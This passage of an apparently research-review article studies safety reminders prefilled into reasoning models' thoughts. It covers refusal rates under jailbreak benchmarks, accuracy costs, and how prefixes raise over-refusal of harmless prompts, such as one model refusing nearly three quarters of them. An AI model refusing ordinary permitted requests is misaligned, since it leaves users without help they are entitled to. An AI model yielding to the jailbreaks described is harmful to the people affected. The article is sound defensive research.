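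The best SORRY-Bench result came from combining the sentence with the Llama 2 safety prompt. With both, R1-32B refused about 87% of the 450 requests, nearly 20 percentage points more than with the prompt alone and more than GPT-4o or o3-mini did. It still complied with roughly 60 requests.

This last combination is the most informative of the three, because the Llama 2 prompt already opens by describing the model as "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant". The prefill repeats those words in the first person and adds almost no new information, so the gain of nearly 20 points is good evidence that a reminder's position matters. It isn't conclusive, since repetition alone might help. A control that repeated the sentence in the prompt would show whether it does.

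Changing "you" to "I" in the reminder has very little effect. When the operator prefilled "You are a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." in the thinking block, XSTest results changed by less than 3 points and SORRY-Bench refusals fell by 0.2 to 3.8. In one example, the model wrote "You can't comply with this request", then switched to the first person in its next sentence and refused.

Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison on R1-7B. They inserted safety reminders at a fixed place in the prompt, the thoughts or the answer, and tested the model on plain requests from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. They labelled the responses with Llama Guard 3 and also searched them for stock refusal phrases.

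| Place of the reminder | Judged safe | Contains a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 52% |
| Prompt | 86% | 77% |
| Thoughts | 100% | 96% |
| Answer | 99% | 71% |

The reminder in the thoughts did best, as it did with Thinking Intervention, but most of the improvement was available without any prefilling. The reminder in the prompt brought a 33-point improvement, compared with 47 points for the one in the thoughts. A reminder in the answer was also just as safe as one in the thoughts, as measured by Llama Guard. Placing the reminder anywhere in the model's own output, whether in its thoughts or its answer, may be what helps.

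Kim and colleagues describe the reminder in the thoughts as "always-on", which may make it a stronger treatment than one opening sentence. The perfect score came with a large rise in refusals of harmless requests and worse results in mathematics. They present the fixed reminders mainly as a contrast to a method that inserts reminders only at certain moments.

### General reminders and stated policies

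"Let's think about safety first" only names a topic, and "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." only describes a character, so neither sentence specifies what the model should refuse. The two papers used different requests and judges, so comparing their results doesn't establish which sentence works better.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* also tests a longer, more explicit opening on R1-32B, in which the model calls itself responsible, rules out harmful or misleading content, and continues, "So I need to verify the dangerousness of the user's request." Compared with the short sentence, this opening raised refusals of unsafe XSTest requests by about 10 points and SORRY-Bench refusals by 3 to 10, but it lowered compliance with safe requests by more than 10 points. Much of the gain could therefore come from the model refusing more requests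 in general, without getting better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

Jeung and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained R1-8B to begin with blunter sentences. The BeaverTails score was 7.7 after training with "Let's think about safety first", 2.7 with an opening that called the request harmful, and 2.0 with one that refused outright. Both blunter openings damaged the model's reasoning much more than the first did. These results come from training, which changes the model's weights, so they only suggest what the same words would do as a prefill.

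Tailoring the reminder to the request has not helped so far. In one variant of Thinking Intervention, a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read R1-32B's thoughts and rewrote them to remove anything unsafe. The fixed sentence scored higher on SORRY-Bench with every prompt tested, though by less than 3 points, and scored lower on XSTest only when there was no safety prompt. Kim and colleagues had R1-7B write its own reminder for each harmful request and inserted it partway through the thoughts. Llama Guard 3 judged 68% of the responses safe, compared with 90% for reminders the team had written in advance. They think the model's own reminders were vaguer because it could see the harmful request when it wrote them.

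The longer XSTest sentence tells the model to check a request but doesn't say which kinds of request to refuse and which to answer, as a policy would. The closest things to a policy in these experiments are in the prompt. The Llama 2 safety prompt lists forbidden kinds of content, and Goal Priority states a rule for resolving conflicts. Both worked better with a general reminder in the thoughts than alone. This suggests that the prompt supplies the rules and the prefill makes the model more likely to apply them, though none of the experiments put the rules in the thinking block for comparison.

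Other researchers made STAR1-32B by fine-tuning R1-32B on about 1,000 examples of reasoning with explicit safety guidelines. Prefilling the Thinking Intervention sentence on this model raised refusals of unsafe requests by another 3 to 5 points on XSTest and 0.2 to 1.8 points on SORRY-Bench. The safety training had already achieved most of the improvement that the sentence brings to a distilled model without such training.

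## Why would a few opening words change the answer?

Part of the effect can be explained without a theory of what happens inside the model. A model continues a prefilled opening exactly as if it had written the words itself, so prefilling gives the same results as sampling a huge number of outputs without a prefix and keeping only those that begin with the chosen words.

Let *x* be the request, *p* the prefilled words and *H* the event that the output is harmful. Bayes' theorem gives

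P(*H* | *x*, *p*) = P(*H* | *x*) × P(*p* | *x*, *H*) / P(*p* | *x*)

The left side is the harmful rate after the prefill. The right side is the default harmful rate times a ratio, the share of harmful outputs that begin with *p* divided by the share of all outputs that do.

Suppose, for example, that 45% of a model's outputs for some request are harmful, and that a certain sentence opens 2% of the safe outputs and 0.4% of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, the sentence would open 110 of the 5,500 safe ones and 18 of the 4,500 harmful ones. So 18 of the 128 outputs that begin with it, or about 14%, would be harmful. If an operator prefills the sentence every time, about 14% of the outputs should also be harmful.

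The effect of an opening depends on how much more common it is among safe outputs than among harmful ones, not on how often the model writes it. An opening a hundred times rarer than this one would work just as well if it were still five times as common among safe outputs as among harmful ones. Even if it sounded sensible, an opening that was equally common in both groups would have no effect.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to estimate the ratio from measured harm rates. On BeaverTails, ZS-SafePath cut R1-7B's share of flagged responses from 41.4% to 22.1%. The odds of a harmful response fell from 0.71 to 0.28, so "Let's think about safety first" would have to be about 2.5 times as common among safe outputs as among harmful ones. The ratio is between 2.2 and 2.5 for the four larger models that Jeung and colleagues tested and 1.8 for R1-1.5B. These figures are rough because the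 identity holds for a single request, while the scores are averages over a thousand. Still, a fairly modest association between how an output opens and how it ends is enough to roughly halve the share of harmful responses.

The identity also requires that the model could have produced the opening under the same sampling settings. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, all experiments ran at temperature zero, where a model has only one possible output for each request. Unless that output begins with the prefilled sentence, the denominator P(*p* | *x*) is zero. The underlying probabilities still guide what the model writes next, but the identity no longer gives the harmful rate.

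Even where it applies, the identity doesn't explain why some openings go with safe endings. One possible explanation comes from research on ordinary chat models, cited by Ri and colleagues. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argued that refusals may depend heavily on a small number of early tokens. If safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin a refusal, whoever writes the beginning of the response can control whether the model refuses.

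### How soon the outcome settles

Results from Ri and colleagues, a Princeton team, suggest that a reasoning model's first words still matter, even though it writes far more before answering than other models do. The team trained classifiers, called probes, on its Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS models, and the probes could predict refusals from the first token of the thinking block. The probes use the hidden state, a list of numbers that the model computes at each token and uses to predict the next one. The team scored them on prompts the probes had not been trained on.

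The team's main measure is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen output that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen one that ended in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95. A control probe that used only the text of the first token scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on all the prompts together, so the information came from the hidden state rather than the word.

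The team also trained probes at 20 points from the start of the user's request to the end of the input. The signal of whether the model leaned toward refusal or compliance was weak over most of the input and rose sharply near the end. A primer therefore comes just after that signal becomes detectable.

However, even if a probe can predict refusals from the hidden state at the first token, the model hasn't necessarily decided by then whether to refuse. That state depends only on the prompt and the first token. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt half the time and always begins its thoughts with "Okay". The probe then receives the same numbers whether the model goes on to refuse or to give a harmful answer, so it can't distinguish the two cases. It can still learn which prompts the model tends to refuse, perhaps because some are more obviously harmful than others.

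Ri and colleagues also cut thinking blocks short and resampled the answers. This experiment is better evidence of early commitment because it shows how much the rest of the block can still change the answer. After the first fifth, the rest changed very little, and for many prompts the outcome may have been nearly certain even earlier.

The thoughts often look more open than that. Ri and colleagues sampled four thinking blocks for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral. Depending on the model, 15 to 34% of the blocks switched between refusal and compliance at least once. For each switch, the team then drew 100 answers from the point just before it and 100 from the point after.

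Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. About three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. With 100 answers on each side, the test would usually miss an effect as small as a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%. But when a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time. This suggests that only a small part of the reasoning affects the answer.

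Ri and colleagues did less with the R1 distillations. For R1-8B they report only how well the hidden states separate outputs that end in refusal from those that end in compliance. They measured this at each point *t* in the thoughts with

*J*(*t*) = ‖*μ*_R(*t*) − *μ*_C(*t*)‖² / *V*(*t*)

where *μ*_R and *μ*_C are the average hidden states of the two groups and *V* is the variation within the groups. The separation was high at the first token, dropped through the middle of the thoughts and rose again at the end. The four main models had the same pattern, but it doesn't show that R1-8B's answers settle as early as theirs.

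Chen and colleagues capped how long the distilled models could think, and the results give mixed support to the idea that these models commit to an answer early. On WildJailbreak, a few dozen tokens of thinking were enough to produce most of the harm, but on StrongReject harm kept rising with the cap, so later thoughts seem to matter more there.

Ri and colleagues also discuss a contrary finding from *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025). By their account, the paper found that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognize harmful prompts and keep a strong internal signal for refusal through most of their thoughts, but that the signal drops sharply in the last tokens before the answer. If that drop were the main cause of harmful answers, a reminder should work best at the end of the thoughts.

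### Moving the reminder

Jeung and colleagues tried a reminder at the end of the thoughts. They compared "Let's think about safety first" at the start of the thinking block with "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety" at the end. On StrongReject, the late reminder left R1-7B's harm score 30.4 points higher than the early one did, and R1-8B's 18.1 points higher. Adding these differences to the scores for the early reminder gives the middle column:

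| Model | No reminder | Reminder at the end | Reminder at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 49.2 | 45.2 | 14.8 |
| R1-8B | 37.3 | 27.9 | 9.8 |

The late reminder lowered R1-7B's score by only 4.0 points, while the early one lowered it by 34.4. With 60 requests, 4 points is less than three maximum-score responses would add, so the late reminder may have had no effect on R1-7B. It lowered R1-8B's score more, but still only about a third as much as the early reminder did.

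The wording changed along with the position, so this isn't a pure test of position. "Lastly" might make safety sound like an afterthought. The scoring could also be biased against the late reminder if the judge read the thoughts, because any harmful material would already be in them before the reminder.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* avoids the first problem by testing the same sentence at the beginning, middle and end of R1-32B's thoughts. With Reminder Prompting also in use, the model refused about 70% of unsafe XSTest requests when the sentence came first, but only about 50% when it came later. It refused about 40% with Reminder Prompting alone, so a late sentence kept roughly a third of the benefit. On SORRY-Bench, moving the sentence later lowered the refusal rate by 10 to 20 points. The paper suggests that reasoning becomes harder to redirect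 the longer it has gone on, which fits early commitment.

A third test, in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, varied how far into the reasoning reminders could be added. It used SafeThink, a defense that adds a reminder when a monitor flags a reasoning step as unsafe. Allowing reminders in only the first one to three steps was usually enough to get most of the benefit. The test covered three models that reason about images as well as text, each on a different set of jailbreaks. It does not show that late reminders fail, because every version of the defense allowed reminders in the first step.

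One earlier result suggests that a strong enough reminder can reverse the outcome even very late. When Kim and colleagues put a reminder in R1-7B's answer, after all the thoughts, Llama Guard 3 classified 99% of the responses as safe, about the same as for a reminder in the thoughts. An early position makes a reminder more effective but doesn't seem to be essential.

### Do models pay more attention to their own thoughts?

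Early commitment doesn't explain why a reminder in the thoughts should work better than one in the prompt, which comes even earlier. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* proposes that reasoning models attend mostly to their own thoughts and hardly at all to the prompt. A model attends to earlier tokens by combining information from them in different proportions, called attention weights, to compute each new token. An attention map is a grid that shows the weights for every pair of tokens.

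The paper compares two maps from R1-14B, both for a question about how people made Molotov cocktails. In one, "You are a safe assistant." followed the question in the prompt. The model reasoned at length and gave instructions, and its later thoughts put little weight on the reminder. In the other, the thinking block began with "I am a safe assistant." The model refused in the next sentence, and the rest of its thoughts put much more weight on the reminder.

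This is weak evidence because it comes from one question and only the final layer of one model. The two outputs also differ greatly in length. The refusal's thoughts are only a few sentences long, so every token in them is close to the reminder and has few other tokens to attend to. In the longer output, the model divides the same total attention among hundreds of tokens. The reminder might therefore have received more attention because the model refused, rather than the reverse.

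Even a fair comparison of attention weights would show only where the model draws information from, not whether that information changed the answer. A better test would block attention to the reminder across many requests and check whether the refusals disappear.

Other results in the same paper count against the broader claim that models neglect the prompt. They come from tests of reminders on IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

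| Model | No reminder | Reminder in the prompt | Reminder in the thoughts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| R1-8B | 56.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| R1-14B | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| R1-32B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| R1-70B | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

A safety reminder in the prompt helped every model. Compared with a reminder in the model's thoughts, it did equally well for R1-7B, better for R1-70B, and only 1 to 3 points worse for the other four. These models clearly use what is in the prompt.

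The difference was larger on the safety tests, where the prefilled sentence alone did better than Reminder Prompting on R1-32B. Perhaps the advantage depends on the task because a safety reminder conflicts with the user's request, while a reminder to avoid commas does not. A reminder that conflicts with the request may have more effect in the model's thoughts than as one more instruction in the prompt, but this is a guess.

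Greater attention to the model's own thoughts also doesn't explain the results of the position tests. A reminder at the end of the thinking block worked less well than one at the start, even though both are part of the model's thoughts and the one at the end is closer to the answer. If greater attention contributes to the effect, it must do so by changing what the model writes next.

### Safe continuations that the model rarely samples

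Prefilling doesn't change a model's weights, so anything the model writes after a primer was already possible without it. Safe behavior is therefore "still in the model" in a trivial sense. The more interesting claim is that a model can be capable of a safe response but almost never give one, and that a few words are enough to bring it out.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* tested this on three models that handle both images and text (R1-Onevision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1), using Hades, a set of jailbreaks that hide harmful content in images. The models generated several candidates for the next step of a partly written chain of thought, and a safety classifier scored each one. Without a reminder, even the highest-scoring of 20 candidates stayed below the safety threshold. After a reminder, generating two candidates was enough for the higher score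 to pass it.

The paper concludes that safe continuations exist but have almost no chance of being selected under a jailbreak. For a single chain of thought, 20 failures would be weak evidence that the chance is so low. If each try had a 10% chance of producing a safe next step, all 20 would still fail about 12% of the time. The same result on three models makes a rate near zero more plausible, though the paper relies on the classifier alone to determine what counts as safe.

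Here, a reminder has to raise the odds of a safe next step by a much larger factor than on plain requests. If 1% of next steps were safe by default and 50% were safe after the reminder, then by the identity, the reminder would have to be 99 times as common before safe steps as before unsafe ones. The BeaverTails scores implied ratios below 3.

"Rarely selected" also describes the R1 distillations poorly on plain requests. R1-8B gave safe responses to nearly half of StrongReject's small split by default, and its near-perfect score under ZeroThink is strong evidence that it can refuse the rest.

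### Which words work?

GPT-4 generated the candidates for SafeThink's reminder by reading unsafe chains of thought and suggesting short phrases that might redirect them. In the comparison of these phrases, two pairs differed only in the last word. "Wait, think again" and "Let's rethink step by step again" left the next steps below the safety threshold, while "Wait, think safely" and "Let's rethink step by step safely" brought them above it.

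Because each pair differs by about one word, the pause alone can't explain the improvement. This also makes it less likely that MoreThink improved safety just by inserting "Wait", although the models and prompts were different. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* concludes more generally that phrases without explicit safety language don't redirect harmful reasoning.

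The safety sentence in Thinking Intervention ("I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant.") seems to contradict this. It doesn't mention safety, harm or danger, but it raised R1-32B's refusals of unsafe requests by about 40 points.

One possible explanation is that the sentence nearly repeats the opening of the Llama 2 safety prompt. If the training data for the Qwen and Llama models included conversations that began with that prompt, the sentence would often have appeared shortly before a refusal. It could then act as a cue for safe behavior, whatever its literal meaning.

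The identity allows for this because an opening only has to be associated with safe endings, not mention safety. The explanation is speculative, but one could test it by prefilling a sentence with the same meaning and no such history, such as "I am a useful, polite and truthful assistant." A much weaker effect would suggest that familiarity matters, while a similar effect would suggest that describing a well-behaved assistant is enough.

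The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. The phrases that failed were instructions to think again, with no hint of how the model should behave, whereas "respectful" and "honest" at least describe good conduct. SafeThink's phrases also had to redirect reasoning already under way in response to a jailbreak, while the Thinking Intervention sentence came before any reasoning and was mostly used with plain requests. A weak cue may be enough before reasoning begins but not after.

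Neither kind of reminder works by meaning alone, and a safety phrase can fail. In one example from Hades, the user asked for help hiding malicious code in a harmless-looking file. The model's thoughts began with "Let's think about safety first", but it went on to consider which file types would attract the least suspicion. In the identity, this is one of the harmful outputs that begin with *p*. This single example was chosen to show SafeThink's advantage over the primer, but it shows that the primer can raise the topic of safety without changing the model's plan.

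### Does a primer make the model deliberate?

Jeung and colleagues describe the primer as a soft signal that makes the model safer by drawing on its own reasoning. On this account, the model thinks about the request, recognizes the danger and refuses for that reason. The primer could also work more simply, by making a refusal the most likely continuation, in which case the rest of the thoughts would not affect the decision.

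Ri and colleagues favor an explanation closer to the simpler account. In their tests, ZS-SafePath reduced the number of switches between refusal and compliance by 40 to 82%, and also made switches that affected the answer rarer. They conclude that such defenses suppress what little deliberation there was.

That conclusion assumes that switches are the sign of deliberation. A model that considered the danger once, reached a sound conclusion and kept to it would have no switches. Fewer switches could therefore mean less deliberation or just less wavering. The increase in refusals of harmless requests is stronger evidence against Jeung and colleagues' account, because a model that thought carefully about safety should be better at recognizing when a request is safe. However, a model can deliberate and still be overcautious.

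The early-commitment result is evidence against models deliberating throughout their thoughts, but they could still briefly assess the request near the start. The first fifth of a long thinking block can contain several paragraphs, which is plenty of room for that. The result also comes from models whose outcomes changed little when thinking was off. Outcomes for the R1 distillations changed a great deal, so their thoughts may have more influence on the answer.

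The amount of reasoning after the reminder varies. After "I am a safe assistant.", R1-14B refused the Molotov question at once, without discussing the user's purpose or the risk. In another example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, a user asked R1-32B for the cruelest possible joke about a disabled colleague. The model ruled out complying in the first sentence it wrote after the reminder, so nearly all of its reasoning was about how to refuse. It wrote several paragraphs about the harm such a joke could do, whether the user had some other need and how to suggest something kinder.

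A simple experiment could separate the two accounts by prefilling the primer, closing the thinking block immediately, and comparing the answers with those the model gives when it can keep thinking. If the harm rates were the same, the thoughts after the primer would not be contributing to safety. ZeroThink, which closes the block with no primer in it, is a rough substitute for this test. It gave lower harm scores than the primer on all five distillations that Jeung and colleagues tested. So in these models, the thinking that follows the primer makes the answers less safe than no thinking at all.

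## What do the prefixes cost in accuracy, refusals and time?

On R1 distillations, ZeroThink always has better harm scores than a safety primer, but harm scores don't measure how a prefix affects harmless requests, which are the majority. A prefix added to every request can make answers less accurate, cause the model to refuse requests it should answer, or change how long users wait. Any loss of accuracy matters because people use reasoning models for hard problems, where the thoughts help.

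### Accuracy in mathematics and science

Jeung and colleagues tested the prefixes on three benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 difficult competition math problems, MATH500 has 500 mostly easier ones, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table shows each model's average accuracy in percent, with the three benchmarks weighted equally.

| Model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | ZS-SafePath |
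|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 52.24 | 37.00 | 37.82 | 49.49 |
| R1-7B | 65.34 | 47.30 | 40.80 | 64.70 |
| R1-8B | 62.73 | 57.22 | 36.58 | 62.15 |
| R1-14B | 75.64 | 45.50 | 47.01 | 76.08 |
| R1-32B | 74.90 | 55.21 | 49.93 | 74.06 |

Truncating the thinking greatly reduces accuracy. LessThink lowered the models' accuracy by 14 to 29 points, and ZeroThink lowered it by 15 to 30 points in four of the five models. The exception was R1-8B, which lost less than 6 points with ZeroThink.

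ZeroThink reduced accuracy most on the hardest problems. R1-14B solved 21 of the 30 AIME problems by default but only 4 with ZeroThink, while its MATH500 score fell from 94.8% to 76.2%. Accuracy would probably fall less on everyday questions that need little reasoning.

The accuracy loss seems to come from closing the thinking block, not from the suggestion to think less. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* tested an opening much like LessThink's. It includes the sentence "I need to solve it without thinking too much" but leaves the block open. On 500 problems from the same collection as MATH500, R1-14B's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.6% and R1-32B's from 90.8% to 90.0%, while their thoughts became 23 to 24% shorter. In Jeung and colleagues' experiment, LessThink, which closes the block, cut R1-14B's MATH500 score by 17 points.

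### Is the safety primer free?

With ZS-SafePath, the average accuracy of the four larger models changed by less than one point, and R1-14B's even rose. The separate scores, first by default and then with the primer, are less reassuring:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Correct answers out of 728 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 36.67 → 30.00 | 34.85 → 37.88 | 85.2 → 80.6 | 506 → 487 |
| R1-7B | 46.67 → 50.00 | 54.55 → 49.49 | 94.8 → 94.6 | 596 → 586 |
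| R1-8B | 53.33 → 53.33 | 44.44 → 52.53 | 90.4 → 80.6 | 556 → 523 |
| R1-14B | 70.00 → 73.33 | 62.12 → 61.11 | 94.8 → 93.8 | 618 → 612 |
| R1-32B | 63.33 → 60.00 | 66.16 → 67.17 | 95.2 → 95.0 | 626 → 626 |

The last column comes from converting the percentages back into numbers of questions, assuming the 198-question version of GPQA, which fits the scores. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark and 1.1 points in the average, so small changes in the average mean very little. R1-14B's average rose because it solved one more AIME problem, although it gave six fewer correct answers overall.

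R1-8B's average hides a real loss. Its MATH500 score fell by 9.8 points, which is 49 problems, while its GPQA score rose by 8.1 points, which is only 16 questions. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

This is about 2.2 points for R1-8B on MATH500 and 5.0 on GPQA. The loss is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the gain is only 1.6 and could easily be due to chance.

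One example shows how a safety sentence can distract a model from mathematics, although it comes from SafePath, the fine-tuned version. The problem gives the price of a scoop of gelato in lire and in dollars and asks how many dollars a million lire would be worth. After "Let's think about safety first", the model reasoned about the importance of reliable exchange rates, assumed a rate and arrived at 1,000 dollars. In its answer, it then used the prices in the problem and gave the correct figure, 1,250 dollars.

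The primer also reduced accuracy in models that reason about images. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* tested the prefixes on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with pictures. Mean accuracy across the models was 63.51% by default, 60.86% with ZS-SafePath, 54.41% with ZeroThink and 52.98% with LessThink. The primer's drop of 2.65 points was much smaller than the drops from truncated thinking, but larger than its average drop in the larger R1 distillations. The paper compared the prefixes with its own defense, SafeThink, so its authors had no incentive to find the best settings for the primer.

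"Nearly free" is a fair description of the primer in three out of four cases for text models with 7 billion parameters or more. An operator would have to test their own model to see whether it behaves like R1-32B or R1-8B.

### Refusing harmless requests

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* provides the main evidence on over-refusal in the R1 distillations. By default, the models it tested answered nearly all of XSTest's 250 safe requests, with partial refusals counted as failures here too. Prefilling "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." lowered the share answered by less than 2 points on R1-14B and R1-32B. The drop was larger on R1-7B and R1-8B, perhaps because smaller models are worse at recognizing that a question containing an alarming word is harmless.

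On R1-32B, the sentence led the model to refuse about 80 more of the 200 unsafe requests and fewer than 5 more of the 250 safe ones. The longer, more explicit opening had a worse trade-off, adding about 20 refusals of unsafe requests and more than 25 of safe ones.

Ri and colleagues tested ZS-SafePath on newer models with a much harder set of 2,885 harmless prompts, drawn from three collections designed to provoke mistaken refusals. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refused both equally often would score zero.

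| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Gap between harmful and harmless, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0% → 13.5% | 7 → 18 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 21.2% → 49.1% | 8 → 20 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 38.5% → 71.9% | 14 → −4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.9% → 48.8% | 29 → 29 |

These increases in refusals of harmless prompts are much larger than on XSTest. With the primer, Olmo refused about half of the harmless prompts and Phi nearly three quarters. Phi refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. The harmful prompts were mostly disguised and the harmless ones were chosen to look suspicious, so a model that reacts to alarming words could easily refuse the harmless prompts and answer the harmful ones.

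Ri and colleagues conclude that the primer and similar defenses mainly trade fewer harmful answers for more over-refusal. That fits Phi and GPT-OSS, but on Qwen and Olmo the gap more than doubled. The gap alone could mislead here, because a model that refuses almost nothing has little room for one. Signal detection theory offers a measure that allows for this:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* and *F* are the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. With the primer, *d*′ rose from 0.43 to 0.63 on Qwen and from 0.26 to 0.53 on Olmo. It barely changed on GPT-OSS and fell from 0.36 to −0.11 on Phi. The primer seems to have helped Qwen and Olmo tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, though *d*′ stayed low in both, and both refused more harmless prompts than without it.

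Nobody seems to have published how often the R1 distillations refuse harmless but suspicious-looking requests with either of the prefixes that truncate their thinking. Jiang and colleagues tested the prefixes on harmful requests, and Jeung and colleagues added tests of reasoning but none of over-refusal.

With ZeroThink, the distilled models scored between 72% and 86% on MATH500, so they don't simply refuse everything. However, math problems look nothing like dangerous requests, so ZeroThink's near-perfect StrongReject scores could still come from models that refuse any prompt containing words like "kill" or "bomb".

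Results from other models suggest that this possibility deserves attention. Without thinking, the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models tended to refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a more extreme case with DirectRefusal, which trains a model to refuse harmful prompts immediately after a fixed thought. After this training, the smallest Qwen3 model refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Training changes a model far more than a prefill does, but the example shows that a benchmark of only harmful requests can miss many refusals of harmless ones.

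### Response time

Jeung and colleagues timed R1-7B and R1-8B on the three reasoning benchmarks. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* timed five multimodal models on 100 jailbreak prompts. The table gives average times in seconds.

| | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | ZS-SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, per benchmark | 1,529 | 464 | 469 | 1,414 |
| R1-8B, per benchmark | 3,087 | 3,023 | 968 | 2,619 |
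| Multimodal models, per prompt | 7.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |

Truncated thinking usually saves time because the model writes less. On R1-7B, ZeroThink cut the time by 70%. The savings varied widely among the multimodal models. ZeroThink cut LLaVA-CoT's response time from 8.7 seconds to 2.8, but VLAA-Thinker's only from 6.7 to 6.4.

ZeroThink saved almost no time on R1-8B and reduced its accuracy only slightly, probably because the model still reasoned in the answer, after the closing tag. LessThink made R1-8B much faster but lowered its accuracy by 26 points. LessThink's sentence, that the model can answer "without thinking much", may have led it to reason less in the answer too. If R1-8B did reason in the answer under ZeroThink, the prefix's effect on it depends on the request, since the model rarely reasoned its way to a harmful answer under the same prefix.

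R1-7B behaved similarly on the hardest problems. ZeroThink cut its time on GPQA from 2,287 to 123 seconds, but on AIME only from 1,056 to 819. Closing the thinking block doesn't always stop a model from working through a difficult problem.

The primer adds only a few tokens and did not slow the models down on average. On MATH500, it cut R1-8B's running time by 30%, from 3,694 seconds to 2,572, but the model also lost 49 correct answers. On GPQA, where R1-8B's accuracy did not fall, its running time hardly changed. The primer may have led R1-8B to stop reasoning too early on MATH500, though token counts would be better evidence of this than running times.

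### Truncating thoughts only for risky requests

An operator could screen incoming requests with a classifier and apply ZeroThink only to those it flags. Most users would then keep the model's full reasoning. A false alarm would do less damage than with a filter that blocks requests, because the user could still get an answer.

Whether this beats a primer on every request depends on the classifier. Let *t* be the share of harmful requests that it flags and *f* the share of harmless ones. With the subscript D for the default and Z for ZeroThink, the expected harm score and accuracy are

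harm = *t* × *H*_Z + (1 − *t*) × *H*_D

accuracy = *f* × *A*_Z + (1 − *f*) × *A*_D

For R1-14B, a false-alarm rate of 1% would lower average accuracy by only 0.3 points, and even 10% would lower it by 3. Catching enough harmful requests is the harder part. R1-14B's harm score is 32.85 by default, 4.25 with ZeroThink and 13.25 with ZS-SafePath. To match the primer, the classifier would have to flag

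(32.85 − 13.25) / (32.85 − 4.25) ≈ 69%

of harmful requests. The figure is 62 to 66% for R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-32B. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the classifier catches a typical sample. In practice it would more easily catch blatant requests, many of which the model would have refused anyway.

A small general-purpose model is not accurate enough for screening. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as a detector of harmful content, with no training for the task. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected an average of 21.7% of the harmful items across nine datasets. Screening with that detection rate would lower R1-14B's harm score only to about 27. When the Llama model reasoned before answering, its overall accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.8%, but it detected only 3.5% of harmful items at the same false-alarm rate, so a screening model should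 probably not reason at length. A classifier built for safety should do better than the Llama model did with or without reasoning.

False alarms would still outnumber correct detections if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. A detector with these rates would flag about 22 of them, along with 999 harmless requests. The users who sent those harmless requests would lose the model's reasoning.

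The operator could also use ZeroThink on flagged requests and the primer on the rest. On R1-14B, flagging even 22% of harmful requests would then lower the expected harm score from 13.25 to about 11.3. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. SafeThink, which screens reasoning steps instead of requests, took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds longer per prompt than the default and left mean MathVista accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.46%.

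To use ZeroThink only on requests that a classifier flags, an operator would need prefill access, a classifier that finishes before the thinking starts, and a threshold tuned on real traffic. They would also need to know how ZeroThink treats harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a classifier is most likely to flag those by mistake.

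## Do the effects survive jailbreaks and repeated attempts?

Classifiers detect openly harmful requests more easily than disguised ones, and the prefixes may also be less effective against disguised requests. A user can also resend a request after a refusal. Jiang and colleagues tested ZeroThink and LessThink against disguised and repeated requests.

The disguised requests were 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The six R1 distillations answered them under the same settings as for StrongReject, and the same judge scored the responses. The table gives Safe@1 in percent. Its last two columns, calculated from the scores, give the share of the default's unsafe responses that LessThink removed on these prompts and on the direct requests in StrongReject.

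| Model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | Removed by LessThink, disguised | Removed by LessThink, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 48.8 | 92.8 | 68.4 | 38% | 64% |
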